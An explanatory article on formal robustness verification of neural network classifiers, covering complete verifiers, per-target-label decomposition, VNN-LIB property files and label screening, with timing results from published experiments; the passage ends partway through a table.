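# Using target labels to guide robustness verification of neural networks

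## Robustness verification and complete verifiers

Robustness verification means proving that a neural network's decision about an input stays the same under every small change to that input. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that a network labels differently, often images that look unchanged to a person. Attack programs can search for such inputs, but a failed search proves little. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, noted that defences which looked successful on publication often fell later to a new class of attack. A verifier covers all the permitted changes at once, but takes much more computing time. One way to reduce that time is to consider the wrong labels one at a time and use information about each to guide the proof.

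### Scores, perturbations and local robustness

A neural network classifier is a function f that takes a vector of numbers, such as the 784 grey values of a 28-by-28-pixel image, and returns one score for each label. The network assigns the input the label with the highest score. It computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function to every entry, except that the last layer has no activation function. One of the most popular activation functions is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

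Take an input x and call the label that the network gives it the true label, t. (Verification sets aside inputs that the network misclassifies from the start.) An adversary may change every pixel by at most ε, so the allowed inputs x′ form a box around x with one dimension per pixel, cut off where a pixel would leave its legal range. An x′ in the box with a different label is an adversarial example. The network is locally robust at x if the box contains none, that is, if

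f_t(x′) > f_j(x′) for every label j ≠ t and every x′ in the box.

The inequality is strict because *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) counts a tie for the highest score as a failure.

A local robustness proof holds for only one image and one ε, so every other image needs its own proof. To rate a whole network, researchers run the verifier on each image in a test set and report the adversarial accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly throughout the box. Tjeng and colleagues determined whether one classifier of handwritten digits was robust on each image in the MNIST test set, with ε = 0.1 and pixel values from 0 to 1. The network failed on 4.38 per cent of the images, including the 1.89 per cent that it misclassified before any change, and the verifier proved it robust on the rest.

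### Why ReLU units make the problem hard

If a network were linear, linear programming (optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints, for which fast algorithms exist) would answer the question, but ReLU units make the network nonlinear. Suppose that the input z of a unit stays between l and u for every image in the box. If l ≥ 0, the unit passes z on unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both situations the unit is linear and is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the unit is unstable, and a verifier has to consider two cases, z ≥ 0 and z < 0. Once it fixes a case for every unstable unit, the whole network becomes linear, but n unstable units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50.

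Better bookkeeping cannot remove this difficulty altogether. Wan and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues with the proof that the decision problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that shows where the hardness comes from, in which Edoardo Manino turned logical formulas into networks. Each formula is an instance of 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list of three-part clauses holds. A formula with v variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs between 0 and 1, c + 2v hidden ReLU units and two outputs. When every input is 0 or 1, the first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy the formula. The second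 output is positive whenever some input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input gives a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would also solve every 3-SAT instance quickly.

Real networks are usually easier to verify than the worst case, and the difficulty depends less on their size than one might expect. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, but different training. One averaged 121 unstable units per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. Solving time correlated much better with the number of unstable units and the number of wrong labels not yet ruled out than with the total number of units.

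### Soundness, completeness and the answer "unknown"

A verifier is sound if it never reports "robust" when the box contains an adversarial example. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof of robustness or a real counterexample. In practice, a verifier can answer "robust", "not robust" or "unknown". A "not robust" answer comes with an adversarial example that anyone can check by running the network on it.

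Incomplete verifiers return "unknown" because they reason about a set of outputs larger than the set the network can reach. If the larger set contains no wrong decision, the network is robust. If it does contain one, the approximation may have introduced it, so the result is inconclusive.

A complete verifier can still run out of time before reaching an answer. Tjeng and colleagues stopped their solver after 1,200 seconds per image. For one digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs, they could establish only that between 14.36 and 30.81 per cent of images failed, leaving roughly one image in six undecided. An earlier incomplete verifier, from the researchers whose training method had produced that network, certified 372 images on which the complete one ran out of time. Under a time limit, a complete verifier therefore won't necessarily settle more images than an incomplete one, though it will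 eventually settle more if the limit is extended far enough.

Rounding complicates soundness in practice, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples that met the specification only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the altered input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose outputs missed their constraints by at most 10⁻⁴ still earned points, but it could not overturn another tool's proof.

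### Computing bounds

A verifier uses bounds in almost everything it does. A unit's bounds are two numbers, l and u, that its value must stay between for every input in the box. The method that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Adding [a, b] and [c, d] gives [a + c, b + d], and subtracting [c, d] from [a, b] gives [a − d, b − c]. Multiplying a range by a constant multiplies both ends, and swaps them if the constant is negative.

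Interval arithmetic can give loose bounds because it doesn't track how each range depends on the inputs. Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny three-layer network. Its inputs are x, between 1 and 3, and y, between 2 and 4. Two hidden units compute 2x + y and x + 2y, and the output is the second minus the first. Interval arithmetic puts the hidden units in [4, 10] and [5, 11], and hence the output in [5 − 10, 11 − 4] = [−5, 7]. But no input can produce an output of −5, because the first hidden unit is 10 only when x = 3 and y = 4, while the second is 5 only when x = 1 and y = 2.

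Symbolic intervals avoid the mistake by carrying formulas forward and putting in numbers only at the end. Both hidden units are positive over the whole box, so their ReLUs change nothing, and the output is (x + 2y) − (2x + y) = y − x. For the given input ranges, the output lies in [−1, 3]. Here the range is exact, and its width is 4 instead of 12.

An unstable ReLU interrupts this, because no single linear formula describes its output. The remedy is linear relaxation, which traps the output between two straight lines:

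s·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope s from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range. For a unit with input in [−1, 13], it is 13(z + 1)/14, which overshoots most at z = 0, by about 0.93. The slope of the lower line can be chosen. A slope of 0 is exact for negative inputs but undershoots by 13 at the right-hand end, while a slope of 1 is exact for positive inputs and undershoots by at most 1. If both ends matter equally, a slope of 1 is clearly the better choice for this unit, and a slope of 0 would be better for a unit with input in [−13, 1].

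These small errors compound because a loose range in one layer widens the ranges in the next, so more units look unstable and each needs a relaxation. Tjeng and colleagues found that on small digit classifiers, the best incomplete methods could certify less than half of the pixel change that the networks withstood.

### Two complete methods

Mixed-integer programming keeps the two cases of an unstable ReLU and hands the choice between them to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must take whole-number values. For a unit with input z and output y, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and require

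y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

These constraints force y = 0 when a = 0 and y = z when a = 1, so they reproduce the ReLU exactly. The solver then looks for a point in the box where some wrong label scores at least as high as the true one, and if no such point exists, the network is robust. If a can also take fractional values, the constraints describe the triangle between the ReLU and the upper line of the linear relaxation. Tighter bounds l and u shrink this triangle and leave the solver less to search. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced l and u with a single symmetric bound, the average time per image rose from 3.5 to about 4,600 seconds.

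A branch-and-bound verifier can search over ReLU cases. It first uses the linear relaxation to compute bounds for the whole problem. If these prove that the true label always scores highest, the proof is finished. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable unit and splits the problem in two, one half with the unit's input at or above zero and the other with it at or below zero. The unit is now linear in each half, which usually tightens the bounds on later units too. The verifier computes bounds for both halves, discards any half that they prove safe, and splits the others again. It can stop early if it finds a real adversarial example. In the worst case it must fix every unstable unit, and linear programming then solves each resulting case exactly. The method is therefore complete, but it can take exponentially long. Verifiers can split the input box instead, which works best when the network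 has few inputs.

### Attacks

Searching for a counterexample takes much less computation than proving that none exists, so several tools attack the network before they attempt a proof. The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a point in the box and computes the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on some measure of error. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error and pulls any pixel that has left the box back to the edge. It repeats these steps, and is often run from many random starting points. An untargeted attack pushes the true label's score down relative to the others and accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack pushes towards one chosen label.

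An adversarial example found by PGD proves that a network is not robust at that input, but PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist. Tjeng and colleagues ran PGD beside their exact solver on classifiers trained for increasing values of ε. At ε = 0.1 on one network, PGD showed that 4.11 per cent of test images failed, while the true figure was 4.38 per cent. At ε = 0.4, on a network trained for that radius, PGD found 39.22 per cent and the true figure was 48.98 per cent.

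Most of the work in a complete verifier goes into proving the properties that hold. The 2026 competition gives a rough measure of how far attacks and simple bounds go by themselves. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, runs PGD and then computes linear bounds, without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winning tool's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. SuperSimple was at a slight disadvantage because it ran without a graphics processor and had no result on some benchmarks, but the gap in proofs is far too wide for that to be the main reason.

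### The size of problem that complete verifiers handle

The winner was α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier from a team led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign that computes its linear bounds on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track (94 per cent), but 1,080 of the 3,373 concern sentence classifiers with only 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 units. The results that Ladner and colleagues report for six of the benchmarks show how the success rate varies between benchmarks.

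| Benchmark | Task | Network size | Instances | Most solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 186 | 186 |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 4,000 parameters | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-100 | Images, 100 labels | 2.5–3.8 million parameters | 200 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | Images, 200 labels | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 178 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Images, 10 or 200 labels | Six convolutional networks | 60 | 38 |
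| VGGNet16 | Images from ImageNet | 138 million parameters | 18 | 18 |

The last row's strong result is partly due to easy specifications. Some let the adversary change only one pixel out of more than 50,000, which leaves few units unstable however large the network is. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet figures understate how well verifiers perform, because the proposers removed the images that a basic bound could already verify. Other benchmarks cover power grids, malware detection, drone controllers and a cut-down object detector.

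On a benchmark of 200 instances with small vision transformers, a tool named ACT reported a proof for every instance, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's perfect score deserves suspicion because the benchmark's proposers had filtered out nearly all images with known adversarial examples, which leaves almost no way to detect a false proof.

Time remains the main obstacle to verification, even for networks trained to be easy to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 timed out. Two of his networks classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs with ten labels, under pixel changes of up to 2/255. For the standard network, the verifier certified 66.04 per cent of test images and left 6.58 per cent undecided, so the true figure could be as high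 as 72.62 per cent. For a wider version, it certified 60.28 per cent and left 14.33 per cent undecided, so the true figure could be as high as 74.61 per cent. Because these ranges overlap, the results do not show which network is more robust.

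## One property for each wrong label

A classifier with ten labels can go wrong in nine ways at a given input, one for each wrong label. Local robustness therefore splits into nine smaller claims, which a verifier can settle one at a time. A target label is a wrong label to which an adversary might move the input. The margin of a target label j at an altered input x′ is

m_j(x′) = f_t(x′) − f_j(x′),

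the true label's score minus the target label's. The network has label-specific robustness for j if m_j(x′) > 0 for every x′ in the box. Wan and colleagues call this property j-robustness, and their Proposition 1 states that a network is robust at x exactly when it is j-robust for every wrong label j.

The network is robust at x exactly when it is j-robust for every wrong label j. If it is robust at x, the true label outscores all the others at every x′ in the box, so the margin of each wrong label j is positive throughout the box. Conversely, if the network is j-robust for every wrong label j, all the margins are positive at every x′ in the box, so the true label always has the highest score and the network is robust. The two conditions are equivalent because both require a positive margin for all inputs in the box and all wrong labels, and the order in which we consider inputs and labels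 doesn't matter.

The negation of robustness is an OR over the wrong labels. Robustness fails if, for some input, the network scores at least one wrong label as high as the true one or higher. A single adversarial example for one label is therefore enough to refute robustness without checking the others, but a proof has to cover all nine.

Wan and colleagues send each label's problem to a back-end verifier, an existing tool adapted to accept a target label, and combine the answers. If the tool finds a counterexample for any label, the procedure stops and returns it. If the tool proves every label safe, the network is robust. If it finds no counterexample but returns "unknown" for at least one label, the overall answer is also "unknown". The procedure is sound if the verifier is sound, and complete if the verifier is complete. For example, if the tool proves eight of the nine wrong labels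 safe for an image of a digit but times out on the ninth, the result for that image is "unknown", but any misclassification would have to be to the ninth label.

### Two definitions of a violation

*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) changed the definition to labeled robustness, which requires only that the network never assign label j to an input in the box. To violate this property, j must score higher than every other label, whereas the 2020 definition is a condition on the margin between j and the true label alone.

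Suppose the network, at some input x′ in the box, gives the true label a score of 1, j a score of 2 and another label k a score of 3. Under the margin definition, both j and k violate robustness because both outscore the true label. Under the winning-label definition, only k does, because the network outputs k. If no other input in the box violates either definition for j, the network is j-robust in the 2021 sense but not in the 2020 sense.

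The two definitions agree once a verifier has checked every label. Ties aside for now, if a wrong label j beats the true label at some input, the highest-scoring label there cannot be the true label, so it violates under the winning-label definition. Conversely, a wrong label that wins has beaten the true label, so it violates under the margin definition. Both definitions therefore pick out the same adversarial examples, but the winning-label definition puts each example under one label, while the margin definition may put it under several.

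For a single label, the margin definition is the stronger requirement, since a label that never outscores the true one can never score highest. Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. Guo and colleagues suggest checking a single label when some mistakes matter more than others. In their example, a self-driving car's network may mistake a dog for a cat but must not mistake it for a car. The winning-label definition fits that case because the vehicle's controller acts on the label it receives. If "cat" scores highest, "car" second and "dog" third, the controller receives the acceptable label "cat". Under the margin definition, this would still be a violation for "car", because "car" outscores "dog".

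The margin definition is much easier to compute with, because a violation is a single linear inequality, f_j(x′) ≥ f_t(x′), whereas to win among ten labels, j must satisfy nine such inequalities at once. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) subtract label j's row of last-layer weights from the true label's row, which gives a network whose only output is the margin. Even Guo and colleagues compare a target label only with the true label when they look for labels to dismiss. This is sound under their definition too, because a label that can't beat the true one can't win.

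### Ties

The papers also treat ties differently. Wan and colleagues count every tie as a failure, whereas Guo and colleagues assign a tied input to the lowest-numbered of the tied labels. Under this rule, if labels 3 and 7 tie for the highest score, the network's output is 3, so the input is an adversarial example for an image of a 7 but not for an image of a 3. The margin is zero in both cases, so a verifier that requires positive margins may reject a network that is robust by Guo and colleagues' definition, but it will never accept one that is not.

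In a third formulation, Tjeng and colleagues look for an input at which the true label scores strictly less than some other label, so a tie is not a violation. But solvers for mixed-integer programs work with non-strict inequalities, so an implementation has to either count ties as violations or require a small gap between the scores.

### One query with a maximum

A verifier can also avoid the split and treat all the wrong labels together. Tjeng and colleagues search the box for an x′ with

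f_t(x′) < max f_j(x′), where the maximum runs over all labels j ≠ t.

The maximum is not linear, so a mixed-integer program needs extra variables to express it. Write y for the maximum and s_j for the score of wrong label j, which lies between bounds l_j and u_j. For each wrong label, Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a_j that can only be 0 or 1, and require

y ≥ s_j, y ≤ s_j + (1 − a_j)(U_j − l_j), and Σ a_j = 1,

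where U_j is the largest upper bound among the other wrong labels. The last condition selects exactly one label. For that label the two inequalities force y = s_j. For the others, the added term U_j − l_j is large enough to make the upper limit harmless. Since y must be at least as large as every score, the solver can only select a label with the highest score.

For example, suppose wrong label A scores between 0 and 5, and wrong label B between 1 and 4. The added term is 4 − 0 = 4 for A and 5 − 1 = 4 for B. At an input where A scores 2 and B scores 3, selecting A would require both y ≤ 2 and y ≥ 3, which is impossible. The solver has to select B, which gives y = 3, the correct maximum.

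But the solver starts from a relaxed problem in which the a's may be fractions. If both equal one half, the limits become y ≤ 2 + 2 and y ≤ 3 + 2, so y can reach 4, which is more than either label scores. If the true label scores 3.5 at this input, the relaxed problem contains a false violation, and the solver has to branch on A and B to remove it. The separate problems for A and B avoid this at this input because the solver compares 2 and 3 directly with 3.5.

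For a digit classifier, the maximum adds at most nine two-valued variables, one for each wrong label, and Tjeng and colleagues leave out any label that their bounds rule out. On the slower of the two digit classifiers with matching architectures, about six wrong labels remained, so the maximum added about six variables to the average of 546 for the unstable ReLUs. A classifier with 200 labels could need up to 199.

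A more serious drawback is that the solver has to consider every wrong label throughout the search. It can discard a case only when no wrong label can outscore the correct one there, and it can't concentrate its bounds on one margin. Wan and colleagues say that fixing a target label drastically reduces the search space. This is a little loose, because the box of inputs and the unstable units stay the same, but the set of outputs that count as a violation shrinks, so the solver can discard cases earlier.

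A drawback of the split is repeated work. All nine problems share the same box and hidden layers, so a tool that treats each problem as new may compute the same hidden-unit bounds and split the same unstable units nine times. Wan and colleagues used their back-end verifiers almost as black boxes, so they did not reuse results from one label on the next. They suggest this may explain some irregular timings and leave reusing results to future work.

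One experiment suggests how much time handling each wrong label separately can add. It ran Neurify, a verifier that refines its linear bounds step by step, on 100 digit images and a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. At the second-largest perturbation, the original tool took 141 seconds, while the version that handled labels separately took 170, plus about two seconds to sort the labels. Both proved six images robust. The extra time may not all come from repeated work, because Neurify also stops after a fixed number of refinements, and the order of the labels affects when it reaches that limit.

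The two approaches must agree if they run to completion in exact arithmetic. The true label's lead over its best rival is the smallest of the margins, and minimising over inputs or labels first gives the same result. The choice between them therefore depends on computing time and how much detail the user wants. Since release R2026a, MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a function for checking classifiers, can return details for each class as well as the overall result.

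### Earlier statements of the equivalence

Wan and colleagues call the equivalence straightforward but write that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated it before. Guo and colleagues repeat this claim a year later. Elsewhere in the 2020 paper, Wan and colleagues more cautiously describe their reduction to separate target labels as "new to some extent".

Earlier work supports the cautious version. Tjeng and colleagues, whose verifier both later papers use, already let the user name a set T of target labels and search for the smallest change that moves an input to any label in T. The search is targeted if T contains one label and untargeted if it contains every wrong label. Their inequality with the maximum is also equivalent to an OR over labels, since a maximum exceeds f_t exactly when at least one of its members does. They did not state that separate proofs for the individual labels together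 prove robustness.

In 2018, Weng and colleagues came closer by defining a certified radius ε_j for each target label j, the largest ε at which their bounds still prove that the true label outscores j. They defined the certified radius against all wrong labels as the smallest ε_j. If the nine radii for an image run from 0.03 to 0.08, the bounds certify the image up to 0.03. At any fixed ε, the bounds certify the image against all wrong labels exactly when they certify it against each one.

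This is the equivalence in terms of distances. Weng and colleagues apply it to what their bounds can prove, while the 2020 proposition by Wan and colleagues concerns whether the network is robust. The reasoning is the same, and Weng and colleagues published it two years earlier. Wan and colleagues were therefore not the first to use the equivalence, though they may have been the first to state it as a proposition.

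### Writing the labels in a VNN-LIB file

Verifiers in the annual competition read their problems in a common format, VNN-LIB. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the format's two parts: the network in the ONNX file format, and a property written in the language of SMT-LIB, an older standard for logic solvers. According to the *VNN-COMP 2025 Report* (Kaulen et al., 2025), each competition instance consists of a property, a network and a time limit. A tool therefore has no other information about which labels its user meant to include.

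The property file for a robustness problem describes the violation. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the format a formal semantics, in which a query is a list of assertions about the network's inputs and outputs. The query is satisfiable if a single input makes all the assertions true together, and unsatisfiable otherwise. "Satisfiable" thus means that an adversarial example exists, and "unsatisfiable" means that the network is robust. For a classifier with labels 0, 1 and 2, where 0 is the true label, the author of the file can write the output condition like this:

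```
(assert (or (>= Y[0,1] Y[0,0])
            (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])))
```

Here Y is a table of scores with one row, so Y[0,1] is the score of label 1. The "or" is true if at least one inequality holds, which matches the OR over labels. Other assertions keep each pixel within its range.

If the file puts the two inequalities in separate assertions, both must hold at the same input, so labels 1 and 2 must both score at least as high as the true label. The verifier would then return "unsatisfiable" for a network that an adversary can push only to label 1, and a careless reader would take this for a proof of robustness. If the file used ">" instead of ">=", ties would no longer count as violations.

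The number type also affects ties. Version 2.0 requires the author to declare a type for the values, such as 32-bit floating-point or real, and the "real" type lets a solver ignore rounding. Two scores near 10 that differ by a ten-millionth can round to the same 32-bit number, so they may tie under the 32-bit type but not under the real type.

A user can also state the property the wrong way round. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output condition as a safe zone that the network's output must not leave. In their example, a cruise-control network's recommended acceleration should stay between −3 and 1. Under the semantics of Roy and colleagues, a file that asserted those limits would be satisfiable if just one input produced a safe acceleration. To find a violation, the user has to assert that the acceleration is below −3 or above 1. For a classifier, the safe condition is that the true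 label beats label 1 and label 2, and its negation is the "or" above. Roy and colleagues note that version 1.0 had no formal syntax or semantics, and that solvers ended up using incompatible variants of the language.

Some query formats cannot express "or". *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) defines the usual query as a network with one conjunction of conditions on its inputs and another on its outputs. A ten-label robustness problem does not fit into one such query, but the problem for each target label does, so the user can submit nine queries. Vehicle is a tool that generates verifier queries from high-level specifications. According to its documentation, one property often has to become many queries for this reason, and Vehicle then combines the answers. The input format therefore sometimes requires the split by target label, regardless of any effect on speed.

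Leaving out a label weakens the claim, whether the author writes one query or nine. Suppose the line for label 2 is missing from the file above. A "satisfiable" answer still comes with a genuine adversarial example, but "unsatisfiable" now means only that label 1's score can never reach the true label's score. An adversary may still be able to change the image so that the network assigns it label 2. Checking the verifier's proof would not reveal this gap, because the proof is correct for the file as written.

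If the file omits a wrong label, the violations it misses depend on how a violation is defined. Suppose the scores are again 1 for the true label, 2 for j and 3 for k, and the file has no property for k. Under the margin definition, the query for j still catches this input because j outscores the true label. Under the winning-label definition, the query misses it because j must also outscore k. Neither definition catches an input where k is the only label that outscores the true one. Someone who cares about only a few harmful labels may omit the rest on purpose, but the resulting proof covers only the chosen labels and does not establish robustness.

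## Ruling out labels that no perturbation can reach

A verifier can skip a target label without weakening the robustness claim if it first proves that no allowed perturbation can make the network predict that label. For many labels this proof requires no search, because bounds on the scores already show that the label's score stays below the true label's. Screening means ruling out target labels this way before the back-end verifier runs. If screening rules out every wrong label, the network is robust at that input and the back-end verifier does not need to run.

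### Comparing score ranges

The simplest screening test compares the ranges of two scores. Suppose that, for every input in the box, the true label's score is at least l_t and target label j's score is at most u_j. The interval test dismisses j if

u_j < l_t.

The proof is that f_j(x′) ≤ u_j < l_t ≤ f_t(x′) at every x′ in the box, so the margin is positive. The bounds must be sound but need not be exact. A loose bound makes u_j too high or l_t too low, which may keep a safe label on the list but cannot remove one that an adversary can reach. If u_j and l_t are equal, Guo and colleagues keep the label because the two scores might tie.

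They illustrate the test with an image of a 7 and a small network. When each pixel may change by 3 grey levels, the test rules out all nine wrong labels. At 5 levels it rules out six of them and keeps labels 2, 3 and 9, and at 7 levels it rules out only labels 4 and 6. The ranges come from symbolic intervals with a linear relaxation for each unstable unit. The difference u_j − l_t also serves as the label affinity, which ranks the remaining labels.

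### Bounding the margin directly

The interval test can fail to rule out a safe label because l_t and u_j may belong to different inputs. It compares the true label's lowest score in the box with the target label's highest, but an adversary has to pick a single image. Weng and colleagues start from this comparison and improve on it by bounding the difference between the scores.

Let h be the vector of outputs from the last hidden layer. The last layer computes each score as f_i = w_i·h + b_i, where w_i is label i's row of weights and b_i its constant. The margin is therefore

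m_j = (w_t − w_j)·h + (b_t − b_j).

Merging the two rows turns the last layer into a single unit, and a verifier can compute a lower bound for it as it would for any other unit. The margin test rules out label j if this lower bound is positive.

Fast-Lin, the bounding method that Weng and colleagues propose, does this without calling a solver. It replaces each unstable ReLU by two parallel lines and works backwards from the merged unit to the pixels. The result is a linear function a·x′ + c that never exceeds the margin in the box. To make this function as small as possible, an adversary moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its coefficient, so the minimum is

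a·x + c − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_n|).

Merging the rows helps because the two labels often depend on the same hidden units. Suppose a hidden unit's output lies between 0 and 10, and its weight is 5 for the true label and 4 for the target label. The interval test sets the output to 0 for the true label and to 10 for the target label, so this unit lowers l_t − u_j by 40. The margin test gives the unit a single weight of 5 − 4 = 1, so the unit contributes at least 0. If the weights had opposite signs, merging would not improve the bound for this unit. The margin test is never worse than the interval test as long as both use the same hidden-unit bounds and the same relaxation lines.

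The margin test needs no more computation than the interval test. For ten labels, the interval test needs one lower bound and nine upper bounds, while the margin test needs nine lower bounds. Both can share the hidden-layer computation.

### A worked example

Guo and colleagues use a small network to show how the interval test works. It has three inputs, with x₁ between 2 and 4, x₂ between 0 and 3, and x₃ between 1 and 6. The three hidden units are

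h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), h₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ − x₃), h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₃).

Their inputs lie in [−4, 4], [−14, −2] and [3, 10]. The second unit therefore always outputs zero, the third always passes its input on, and only the first is unstable. The relaxation traps it between two lines:

½x₁ − x₂ ≤ h₁ ≤ ½x₁ − x₂ + 2.

Without h₂, the four scores are f₁ = h₁ + 2h₃, f₂ = h₁ − h₃, f₃ = h₁ + h₃ and f₄ = 2h₁. Substituting the lines and taking the minimum and maximum over the inputs gives the ranges [4, 24], [−11, 0], [1, 14] and [−4, 8].

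Guo and colleagues then assume that label 3 is the true label. Its score is at least 1 and label 2's score is at most 0, so the interval test rules out label 2 and keeps labels 1 and 4. The arithmetic is correct, but label 3 cannot be the true label. The difference f₁ − f₃ equals h₃, which is x₁ + x₃ and is at least 3 throughout the box, so label 1 outscores label 3 at every input there, including the unperturbed one.

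The example works if label 1 is the true label, and it then shows how much the two tests can differ. The interval test still rules out label 2, because 0 is less than 4, but it keeps labels 3 and 4, whose upper bounds are 14 and 8. The margin test rules out all three.

| Target label | l₁ − u_j (interval test) | Margin | Lower bound (margin test) | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3h₃ | 9 | 9 |
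| 3 | −10 | h₃ | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 2h₃ − h₁ | 3 | 4 |

For label 3, the interval test compares a score of 4 for label 1, calculated at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3, x₃ = 1, with a score of 14 for label 3, calculated at x₁ = 4, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 6. In the margin, the unstable unit h₁ cancels, so the bound is exact. For label 4, h₁ remains with a negative sign, and its upper line gives

2(x₁ + x₃) − (½x₁ − x₂ + 2) = 1.5x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 2.

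The minimum is 3 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 3, at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1. The true margin at that input is 6 − 2 = 4, so the relaxation underestimates it by 1.

Merging the rows before the relaxation gives tighter bounds in this example. Subtracting label 3's finished upper formula from label 1's finished lower formula instead gives x₁ + x₃ − 2, which has a minimum of 1. The same method also gives 1 for label 4. These bounds are enough to rule out both labels here, but each is 2 lower than the bound from merging first, because the subtraction uses the lower line for h₁ in one score and the upper line in the other.

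### How much time screening saved MIPVerify

Guo and colleagues timed four verifiers with and without target labels on the first 100 images of the MNIST test set. They used eight networks, three fully connected and five convolutional, with between 48 and 48,064 ReLUs. Three of the convolutional networks were robustly trained. Not every tool could read every network. Each run had a limit of three hours on a 32-core machine, and the times below are totals over all correctly classified images. The values of ε are in grey levels, apparently out of 255, so ε = 1 is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ε = 25 is about 0.1.

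Wan and colleagues had run a smaller version of the experiment a year earlier, using only the fully connected networks. Their paper includes the full timings for MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues. The smallest network has two hidden layers of 24 units and classifies 99 of the 100 images correctly.

| ε | Robust images (of 99) | MIPVerify alone (s) | Screening and sorting (s) | MIPVerify afterwards (s) | Time saved |
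|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 84.20 | 0.15 | 2.18 | 97% |
| 3 | 93 | 275.48 | 0.20 | 70.82 | 74% |
| 5 | 85 | 526.75 | 0.37 | 348.12 | 34% |
| 7 | 53 | 764.89 | 0.44 | 692.29 | 9% |
| 9 | 37 | 996.45 | 0.49 | 971.56 | 2% |
| 11 | 19 | 1,217.51 | 0.51 | 1,210.78 | 0.5% |

At ε = 1 the run became 36 times faster, and at ε = 11 it saved 6 seconds out of 20 minutes. Most of the gain at small ε must come from screening. The new version also sorts the surviving labels, but that can't explain the gain, because on a robust image the verifier must rule out every surviving label regardless of order. The run at ε = 1 took 2.18 seconds, about as long as MIPVerify alone takes on two or three average images, and three images were not robust. Screening probably verified nearly all of the other 96 without MIPVerify.

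The gain shrinks faster on larger networks. With two hidden layers of 100 units, the time fell from 1,034 to 61 seconds at ε = 1, but only from 8,302 to 7,636 at ε = 5, and both versions timed out at ε = 7. With five hidden layers of 100 units, it fell from 3,803 to 2,741 seconds at ε = 1, a saving of 28 per cent. All 99 images were robust, meaning no other label was reachable, so a perfect screening test would have removed all the work. After five layers, the ranges from symbolic intervals were too loose to rule out every label.

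A tighter test would have made verification much faster on that network. In the same paper, Wan and colleagues ran DeepZ, an incomplete tool that encloses the reachable values of each layer in a simple geometric shape. DeepZ proved all 99 images robust in 95 seconds. Screening with DeepZ first would have left no images for MIPVerify, the complete verifier, to check, and would have cut the run from 2,741 seconds to about 95. Wan and colleagues did not try the margin test, which Weng and colleagues had published two years earlier.

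In 2021, Guo and colleagues added two convolutional networks to the MIPVerify runs and found larger gains on them than on the fully connected ones. They attribute this to the robust training that both networks had received and to convolution, which they say improves feature extraction. Their experiment can't separate the two effects, because none of the fully connected networks had robust training and MIPVerify could not run on the two convolutional networks that lacked it.

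### The 218-fold speed-up

The largest speed-up in the 2021 paper, 218 times, was for DeepZ, an incomplete verifier, on a convolutional network with 5,704 ReLUs at ε = 5. Guo and colleagues report an "acceleration rate", which is the speed-up minus one, so a rate of 0 means no gain. The table gives their times for this network, the speed-ups calculated from those times, and the speed-ups calculated from their reported rates.

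| ε | Images proved (of 100) | DeepZ alone (s) | Screening and sorting (s) | DeepZ afterwards (s) | Speed-up from the times | Speed-up from the printed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,039 | 10.0 | 0.22 | 199 | 198 |
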